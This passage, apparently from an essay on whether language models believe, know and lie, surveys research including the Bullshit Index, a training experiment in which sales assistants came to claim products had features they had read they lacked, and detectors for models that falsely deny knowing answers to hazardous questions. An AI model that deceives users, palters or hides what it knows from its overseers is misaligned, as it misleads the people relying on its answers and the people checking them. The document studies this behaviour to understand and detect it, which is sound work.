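Fisher therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require the model to have a mind. A model bullshits if it answers a factual question with a claim it hasn't first assessed for truth. Unlike the definition of soft bullshit, this one allows a model to stop bullshitting. In October 2023, ChatGPT answered a prompt from Fisher with a detailed story about John Major, the former British prime minister, falling into a pond in front of photographers. When Fisher repeated the prompt in November, ChatGPT answered that there was no record of such an incident. Fisher suspects it had begun to check its answers, though a change in one answer is weak evidence of that.

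*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) also tries to assess models without attributing beliefs to them. Its test is whether a model asserts things more firmly than its evidence allows. For example, a model without access to shipping records may tell a customer that a parcel should arrive within three to five business days. An observer can criticise this unsupported confidence without deciding what the model believes. Like the rule against negligent falsehoods, this is a sensible standard for judging answers, but it can't distinguish the five states of the mattress assistant, since any of them could produce an overconfident claim.

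Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument has a similar limitation, because its conclusion is the same for every language model, however the model behaves. Even if training rewards only convincing text, a model may learn to keep track of the truth because this helps it to be convincing. Experiments are needed to find out whether its claims depend on what it takes to be true.

### An index of indifference

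Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure this dependence across many statements. For each statement, p is the probability that the model gives to its being true, and y is what the model claims, with 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The *Bullshit Index* is

BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y:

r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average p for the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is the average for those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of p, and q is the share of statements that it claims are true.

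Suppose a shop sells 20 mattresses. The assistant gives a probability of 0.9 that each of ten relieves back pain, and 0.1 for each of the other ten. The table shows the index for four ways of talking to customers. (The figures are invented.)

| What the assistant does | Praises, of the ten it thinks work | Praises, of the ten it thinks useless | r | Bullshit Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says what it believes | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
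| Says the opposite | 0 | 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Sells | 10 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Liang and colleagues use the sign of r to separate sincerity from lying, since an honest assistant and one that reverses all its beliefs both have an index of 0. But few liars reverse all their beliefs. The assistant in the last row tells the truth when doing so helps sell a mattress and contradicts its belief when the truth wouldn't help. Its index would be the same whether it was a calculating liar or largely indifferent to the truth. For an assistant that praised all 20 mattresses, the index would be undefined, because a correlation can't be calculated when every claim is the same.

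The index also needs a measure of belief. Liang and colleagues ask the model a multiple-choice question and take p from the probability it gives to the first word or word fragment of its answer. Keeling and Street's doubts about treating such probabilities as credences apply here too. A bad measure of belief would also bias the index toward finding bullshit. If the multiple-choice question produced random values of p, r would be close to zero for every model, and even a perfectly honest model would appear to be bullshitting.

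### The effect of training on human feedback

To find out what makes models indifferent to the truth, Liang and colleagues used 1,200 shopping scenarios in which an assistant can see a product's features but the customer sees only the price. They made three versions of each, in which the assistant had information that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information about the feature. They compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying users. The table shows how often the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 claimed that the product had the feature.

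| What the assistant had read | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.216 to 0.355. Liang and colleagues conclude that the training made the model less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it.

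They call the positive claims in the last two rows deception. But many of the claims in the middle row are closer to bullshit than to lies, because an assistant that has read nothing about the feature may have no belief to contradict. The claims in the bottom row are better candidates for lies because they contradict something the assistant had read.

Before training on human feedback, the model's claims depended strongly on what it had read, which is evidence against the view that language models are always indifferent to truth. The results after training fit DeVilling's argument that people who rate answers prefer confident, complete ones and so teach models to sound as if they know. But the experiment used only two small models and rewarded immediate satisfaction in a sales setting, so it shows that training on human feedback can make a model more indifferent to truth, not that it usually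 does.

Liang and colleagues also had another language model look for four kinds of misleading language:

- *Empty rhetoric* sounds good but has no content.
- *Weasel words* avoid a firm claim, as in "studies suggest it may help".
- *Unverified claims* are confident statements without evidence.
- *Paltering* is the use of true statements to mislead.

All four became more common after the training. Paltering also became more damaging, and its estimated harm to customers who relied on the assistant nearly doubled. Asking models to reason before they answered consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering.

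Paltering doesn't fit Frankfurt's definition of bullshit well. An assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out its high risk may be choosing its facts very carefully, as a liar does. The judgements are also rather subjective. The people who labelled the same texts for comparison hardly agreed with one another, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The language model matched their majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time.

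### Are wrong answers mostly made up?

Yang and colleagues assume that a model's wrong answer to a general-knowledge question is probably made up, not sincerely believed. They present this as a hypothesis and don't apply it to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

Some later results fit the assumption. Kalai and colleagues got three different wrong birthdays from DeepSeek-V3, as one would expect if the model was making them up, since a model that believed one of the dates would have repeated it.

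Other results suggest that a wrong answer needn't be either a pure invention or a settled false belief. A model can have the right information and fail to find it, as happened when Gemma gave its wrong answer about the Volvo bus and when Calderon and colleagues' models couldn't recall facts they had stored.

How often a model makes things up also depends on its training. When Llama 3 had no information about whether a product had the desired feature, it claimed that the product did about a fifth of the time before training on human feedback and more than four fifths of the time afterwards. An assumption that was reasonable for 2023 models may therefore not hold for others.

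Liang and colleagues apply the same distinction to hallucinations, classing those that follow a model's inaccurate beliefs as honest mistakes and those that disregard its beliefs as bullshit. But the index is a single figure for a whole set of claims, so it doesn't show what share of a model's wrong answers are of each kind.

Researchers could test the assumption directly by collecting a model's wrong answers and repeating each question in different words. If the answers vary, the model is probably making them up. A stable answer could still be a guess, because a model with no information about Australia's capital might name Sydney every time because it is the best-known city. They could then ask the model to plan a visit to the Australian parliament. If it books a hotel in Sydney, it is at least relying on its answer.

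### Lies about what a model knows

A model can also lie about its own knowledge, usually by claiming not to have an answer. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) study such lies in *The Geometry of Lies*, using the Liars' Bench benchmark. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's default belief.

In one part of the benchmark, a model sees a multiple-choice question about a hazardous subject and has to report only whether it knows the answer. Llama 3.3 told 139 lies, and in 125 of them it denied knowing an answer that it could give elsewhere. Another 135 denials were true, and these were among its 2,000 honest responses.

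The wording of the responses makes a detector's overall score misleading. Most honest responses claim knowledge, so a rule that flagged every denial, without looking at any activations, would have an AUC of 0.916. But it would also flag all 135 honest denials. Al Zami and colleagues built one detector from the difference between the model's activations when it played characters who concealed what they knew and when it played candid ones. This detector made nearly the same mistake as the rule. It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, so it was mostly detecting the words "I don't know".

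For a fairer test, they compared only responses that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Llama gave this response 78 times when it knew the answer and 112 times when it didn't. To separate the two groups, they built a *knowledge direction* in four steps:

1. *Collect two sets of questions.* The model can answer the 60 questions in one set. Nobody can answer the 60 in the other, because they ask for private, unrecorded details about real places.
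2. *Write the same denials after every question.* The researchers wrote two slightly different denials for the model and added each to all 120 questions, which gave 240 texts.
3. *Record the activations.* They took them from the middle layer and averaged them over the words of the denial.
4. *Subtract one average from the other.* The direction is

v = h(known) − h(unanswerable)

where h is the average activation for each set. The researchers scaled v to a length of 1. The score for a new response is the dot product of its activations with v, and a higher score suggests a lie.

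Both sets contain the same denials, so their wording can't cause the difference. The method also doesn't need examples of lies that the model wrote itself.

The table shows how well the direction separated lies from honest denials with the same wording (for Gemma, the same opening sentence). The last column gives the AUC that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded. This threshold is well above 0.5 because lies and honest denials follow different questions, so even a random direction can partly separate them.

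| Model | AUC of the knowledge direction | AUC that 2.5% of random directions exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Llama | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Qwen | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction did clearly better than chance on two models and only slightly better on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, though that test included only 34 lies. On Llama, a conventional probe trained on honest and deceptive statements did about as well. The direction is also too weak to support accusations of lying. With a cut-off that flagged 1% of the honest responses, it caught an average of 21% of the lies across Llama's five datasets.

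The direction may not reflect what the model knows. The two sets of questions differ in topic and form, and a program given only the text could tell them apart 95% of the time. The researchers then had Claude write a more closely matched set, on which the program's accuracy fell to 86%, and got nearly the same direction. But the honest denials in the benchmark concern questions that have answers the model lacks, whereas nobody could answer the questions used to build the direction. Al Zami and colleagues say their results are consistent with the direction reflecting what the model knows but don't establish it.

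A further test used models trained to conceal that they knew the user's gender. On Llama, the knowledge direction had an AUC of 0.861, just above the 97.5th percentile for random directions (0.824). On Mistral, its AUC was 0.440, no better than chance and far below the 97.5th percentile for that model (0.765).

"Knows" is the right word in this research because it is part of what the model says. "I do not know the answer" is false if the model knows the answer and true if it doesn't. But whether the denial is a lie depends on what the model believes about its own knowledge. With a for the answer, K for "knows" and B for "believes":

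- The denial is false if K(a).
- The denial is a lie if B(K(a)).

Denying knowledge falsely is different from denying it dishonestly. Radford's quiz contestant, who has learned the date of Queen Elizabeth's death but thinks he is guessing, would be wrong to say that he doesn't know it, but he wouldn't be lying. A model might also be convinced of a wrong answer to a hazardous question and deny knowing the answer to withhold it. Its denial would be dishonest but true, since nobody can know a wrong answer. A knowledge direction that worked perfectly would flag the contestant's denial but not the model's.

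## The objection that "knows" treats a program as a person

Accusing a model of lying about what it knows assumes that it can know things. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, questions that assumption in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He thinks words such as "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see language models as more human than they are. The objection applies to both words, so replacing one with the other doesn't answer it.

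### Shanahan's argument

1. *A bare language model continues text.* Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", it computes which words are likely to come next in human writing. "Neil Armstrong" is a good continuation, just as "little star" is a good continuation of "Twinkle, twinkle".
2. *Knowing which words come next isn't knowing a fact.* A model may in some sense know that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is". That is different from knowing where Burundi is. Someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" although there is no fact there to know.
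3. *Belief requires the ability to check.* A person who says that Burundi is south of Rwanda can look it up, ask someone who knows the region, argue about it and change their mind.
4. *A bare model can't do any of this.* It has no access to anything against which to measure its words. It therefore doesn't "really" know or believe anything.

Shanahan accepts that a bare model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does. But saying that Wikipedia knows where Burundi is would be a figure of speech.

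Shanahan doesn't object to such figures of speech in general. People say that a phone thinks they are in the car park, and this does no harm because nobody tries to reason with the phone. But language models are so convincing that people may forget the words are shorthand. He commends Meng and colleagues, who edited facts in GPT models, for calling what they edited "factual associations".

### Systems built around a model

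A chatbot consists of a model and software that tracks whose turn it is and adds hidden instructions. Shanahan thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has beliefs, though he answers no for a simple question-answering system. He finds talk of belief less problematic for a system that checks its guesses about an image and learns from its mistakes. He is still cautious about SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to choose actions such as finding a sponge. A user might say the robot knew a cup was within reach, but a careful engineer might not want to say it understood the situation.

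Some readers concluded that Shanahan considered language models mere predictors of the next word, which could never have beliefs. He rejects this reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024). When he says that models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" doesn't always suit what a model says, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. A footnote in the first paper had already made a similar point, so his emphasis has changed more than his position. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), which he co-wrote, also says that current models are surely more than "stochastic parrots", critics' term for programs that string words together without meaning.

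The 2024 note ranks systems by how well the word "belief" fits them. Bare models rank lowest, followed by text-only chatbots, systems that also take in images, systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and, ranked highest, robots and characters in virtual worlds. Shanahan thinks the word originally belongs to situations such as one person asking whether a pot is full and another going to look and reporting back. A text-only chatbot can't go and look. Many of today's assistants can search the web and run code, which puts them above text-only chatbots in the ranking.

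*AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further, and concludes that *language agents* have beliefs and desires on a wide range of philosophical accounts. Language agents are systems built around a language model that keep their working information in ordinary sentences. Accounts that require an internal organisation like a human's could still exclude them.

### Whether predicting text rules out belief

Levinstein and Herrmann, whose probes failed on negated statements, don't conclude that models lack beliefs. They think Shanahan's argument confuses what a model produces with how it produces it. An investor may care only about profit, but she needs beliefs about companies to earn it. Similarly, a model may predict text better if it keeps track of what is true.

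Levinstein and Herrmann don't say that learning about the world must help a model predict text. Philosophers and biologists have built models of situations in which an organism gains nothing by learning about its surroundings, and predicting text could turn out to be like that. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely a question for experiments.

This is a good reply to Shanahan's claim that a bare model's mechanisms "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of its words, since predicting text doesn't rule out such sensitivity. But it doesn't answer his third step, about checking claims against the world. Levinstein and Herrmann also admit that they haven't fully answered the worry that models predict words without any model of the world. They suggest finding the hidden variables that a language model uses and asking whether these are the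 kind of thing that can be true or false. For example, someone who predicts coin tosses may use an estimate of how biased the coin is, and that estimate can be wrong.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports some of the evidence they wanted. (The "heads" are attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words.) It applies the four standards that Herrmann and Levinstein later proposed for calling something inside a model a belief. Large models were highly sensitive to truth, and their behavior changed reliably when their activations were altered along the direction a probe had found. Probes trained on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The paper argues that these results support attributing beliefs to the models on some standard accounts, such as a minimal form of functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. Someone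 who thinks that belief requires going to look at the pot could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs.

### Belief as a way to predict behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term *intentional stance* for interpreting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. Shanahan uses this idea to excuse loose talk about phones, but Dennett himself was more willing to attribute beliefs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein class him as an *interpretationist*, someone who thinks that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and beliefs and desires best explain it. On this view, what goes on inside the system doesn't directly matter.

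Some behaviour of language models is easier to describe in terms of what the model expects and wants than in terms of its billions of parameters. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to share a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. An older version of ChatGPT tended to make more generous proposals if it had previously been the one responding.

Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, much as Smith and colleagues do with their triangle of beliefs, desires and actions.

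Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat to this view. Rewording a prompt slightly can change a model's behaviour so much that no single set of goals explains it. They offer two possible replies, and both create problems for research on lying.

The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs. But MASK compares a model's statements under pressure with its statements in a separate, neutral conversation. If the two conversations involve different agents, a difference between their statements is a disagreement rather than a lie.

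The second reply is that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the varied answers. Inconsistent answers would then be evidence that the model says things it doesn't believe. This may be right in some cases, but without independent evidence of the goal, an observer could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

### Representations inside models

Goldstein and Levinstein rely mainly on what researchers have found inside models. They take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. The internal states have to:

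- carry information about the world;
- affect what the system does;
- take part in recognisable patterns of reasoning;
- have a structure that mirrors what they represent;
- result from a process of selection, which for a model is training.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that researchers trained on lists of Othello moves, with no description of the rules or the board. A probe could read from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. To check that the model used this information, researchers edited the activations for a square and looked for a matching change in the moves it predicted. The model also hadn't simply memorised its training games. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and the model did equally well on games that started with a move the researchers had left out of its training.

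The first condition doesn't by itself allow for false beliefs. On the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state carries the information that p only if p is certain given that state. No state can carry the information that Sydney is Australia's capital, because it isn't, so "information" in this sense applies only to truths, as "knows" does. To explain how a model could represent a falsehood, Dretske needs something more, such as what the state came to indicate during training.

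Goldstein and Levinstein also consider the philosopher Grace Helton's argument, similar to Shanahan's third step, that a belief must be able to change in response to strong evidence. A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it might seem to have no beliefs. But a model can adapt to what it reads during a conversation, as the mattress assistant does if it drops its claim after reading the trial report. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that the activations in a conversation could be beliefs even if the fixed parameters are not. On that view, a model might not believe a fact that is stored in its parameters but never active in a conversation.

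Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs, which would also require stable dispositions to act. In the version published in 2026, they add that questions about representation mainly concern the model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot. Ren and colleagues, who built MASK, cite this work to support talk of belief, saying that internal models of the world could be a source of beliefs. The work supports the claim about internal models much better than the claim about beliefs.

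### Taking "knows" literally

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They infer that it has the mental states that normally go with understanding and answering. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), a critical response, quotes their thesis that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that can know, believe and desire things. Cappelen and Dever deny that this is loose talk or pretence, but leave consciousness aside.

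They accuse sceptics of two fallacies. The first is inferring from "ChatGPT predicts text" that "ChatGPT *just* predicts text". A hundred-dollar bill is made of dyed fibres, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The second is treating poor performance as evidence that a system has no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and nobody doubts that they have thoughts.

The first charge is weak against Shanahan, who has said he doesn't mean "just" that way. The second is fair, but people have plenty of other evidence that children think. Cappelen and Dever argue that language models either meet proposed requirements for belief, such as being in touch with the world, or don't need to, often by pointing to the variety of human abilities.

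These views differ in what could refute them:

| View | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Shanahan: a simple chatbot doesn't believe things in the full sense | It turns out to be able to investigate a question and change what it says and does in response |
| Levinstein and Herrmann: a model may need beliefs to predict text | Nothing inside models tracks truth, or removing what does makes no difference to their predictions |
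| Dennett: a system has beliefs if attributing them explains its behaviour | The behaviour is too erratic for beliefs and goals to predict it, or a simpler description predicts it as well |
| Goldstein and Levinstein: models represent the world | Models don't use the information that probes find, or their success comes from memorised examples |
| Cappelen and Dever: ChatGPT literally knows and believes | It isn't really answering questions, for instance because its replies don't depend on what people ask |

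The last row is the hardest to fill in. Cappelen and Dever call their approach evidential, but they give little weight to the evidence sceptics usually offer: the program's mistakes and descriptions of how it works.

More experiments may not settle the matter, because the people debating it disagree about what belief is. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the possibility that there is no fact about how existing concepts of mind apply to such unfamiliar systems.

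### Judging statements without attributing a mind

One way to avoid this dispute is to assess a model's statements without asking what it thinks. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling calls this approach *functional epistemology*. DeVilling holds that models have no beliefs or intentions, but that their statements still work as knowledge claims because they present something as justified and reliable.

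DeVilling proposes a *confidence-evidence ratio*:

Φ = expected confidence of the wording / expected support from evidence

A ratio near 1 means the wording fits the evidence. A much higher ratio means the model is overclaiming, and a much lower one means it is hedging too much. DeVilling offers the ratio as an ideal, since nobody yet has a good measure of the support. The table applies it to three statements, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

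| Statement | Confidence | Support | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This mattress relieves back pain", based only on a brochure | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 |
| "I can't say whether it helps", after reading a good trial | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| "The capital is Canberra", from a model that takes it to be Sydney and wants to mislead | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |

The second statement could come from a timid assistant or from one withholding what it has read, and the third is dishonest but gets a perfect score. The ratio therefore doesn't separate lies from mistakes, and DeVilling didn't design it to.

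DeVilling's approach doesn't rely only on the model's statements either. In one example, a model states flatly that Thomas Newcomen invented the first practical steam engine in 1712, although it is only 60% confident. The criticism is that the wording hides the model's doubt. But the 60% appears nowhere in the answer, so the critic has to find it inside the model.

A behavioural test can do better if it compares several situations. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from the Liars' Bench dataset, and counts a reply as a lie if researchers told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This separates lying from ignorance without mentioning a mind. But it covers only requested lies, and it excludes questions the model usually answers falsely.

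MASK includes those subjects, but it calls the model's neutral answer a belief. The philosopher David Chalmers has suggested the term *quasi-belief* for what a system seems to believe, leaving open whether the belief is genuine. A lie could then be defined as a statement that contradicts a quasi-belief. That removes the claim about minds, but researchers still have to identify the quasi-belief, which poses the same difficulties as measuring belief.

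### Knowledge neurons

Technical-sounding terms can also overstate a finding. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues reported finding *knowledge neurons* in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. A neuron here is a single unit in one of the model's layers. The researchers used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each neuron contributes to the probability of a given answer. The neurons that contributed most to an answer such as "Paris" seemed to store the corresponding fact.

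Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, applied the same method to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers. Balogh had already picked out 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons that seemed to be involved in *routing*, that is, in whether the layer adjusts a prediction that earlier parts of the model have nearly completed. Three results suggested that the supposed knowledge neurons did this too:

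- *The same neurons kept appearing.* Balogh took the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each of 20 factual prompts. On average, 7.3 of them were routing neurons, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. Eight routing neurons each appeared for at least 16 of the prompts. Neurons that stored particular facts should have differed from one fact to the next.
- *Switching them off helped.* When Balogh set the 20 neurons to zero, the probability of the right answer *rose* by an average of 8 percentage points. It rose for 17 prompts, hardly changed for two and fell for one. Removing a store of facts should have lowered it.
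- *Moving them didn't move facts.* Balogh copied the neurons' activations from a prompt about one country's capital to a prompt about another's. In five attempts, the fact never came along.

Balogh compares the neurons to highway signs. Changing a sign can send drivers to the wrong city, but the city isn't stored in the sign. Integrated gradients measures the neurons' influence, but the name "knowledge neurons" implies that they store knowledge.

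The new result also covers only one layer of one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts. The comparison with chance exaggerates the overlap, because the method selects influential neurons and routing neurons are influential. Balogh also suggests that ROME, the method that changed a model's answer about the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome, changes routing rather than stored facts. But ROME edits a layer in the middle of the model, and Balogh accepts that middle layers may help bring out the right answer in a way the last layer doesn't.

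"Belief neurons" would have been no better. The mistake was to choose a label that implied more than the experiment had shown, which can happen even when the label doesn't refer to minds. Wu (2026) warns more generally in *Map Users and Mapmakers* that even when a model uses the information a probe finds, it may lack other abilities the label suggests. Two programs could have the same map of six places and plan every route equally well, although only one could draw a new map from reports about somewhere else. Saying that both "know geography" would hide this difference.

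### Is "knows" a smaller claim than "believes"?

Everyday talk about devices gives little reason to think so. The phone in Shanahan's example "thinks" its owner is in the car park. If the owner were there, most people would say that the phone "knows" it. In his later note, Shanahan imagines telling a colleague that ChatGPT *knows* the colleague is a computer scientist but *thinks* the colleague wrote a paper that Shanahan has never heard of. He changes verbs because he accepts the first claim and doubts the second, not because he attributes more of a mind to ChatGPT in one than in the other.

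Taken literally, "knows" is a stronger claim than "believes", since on the traditional analysis knowledge requires truth and justification as well as belief. Some sceptics say a language model can't have justification, and Cappelen and Dever reply that models do have evidence for what they believe. Someone who says only that a model believes something doesn't need to settle this dispute.

The noun "knowledge" is less open to this objection than the verb "knows". Books and databases contain knowledge, and nobody thinks this gives them minds. Shanahan accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a bare model, but finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something completely passive. "Latent knowledge" can be used in the same modest sense. But researchers often move from the noun to the verb, from "the model contains knowledge of the answer" to "the model knows that its answer is wrong", and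 the second claim needs much more evidence than the first.

Honesty research needs something closer to the second claim. An encyclopedia can give the right population for Burundi on one page and a misprint on another. The misprint contradicts knowledge the encyclopedia contains, but it isn't a lie.
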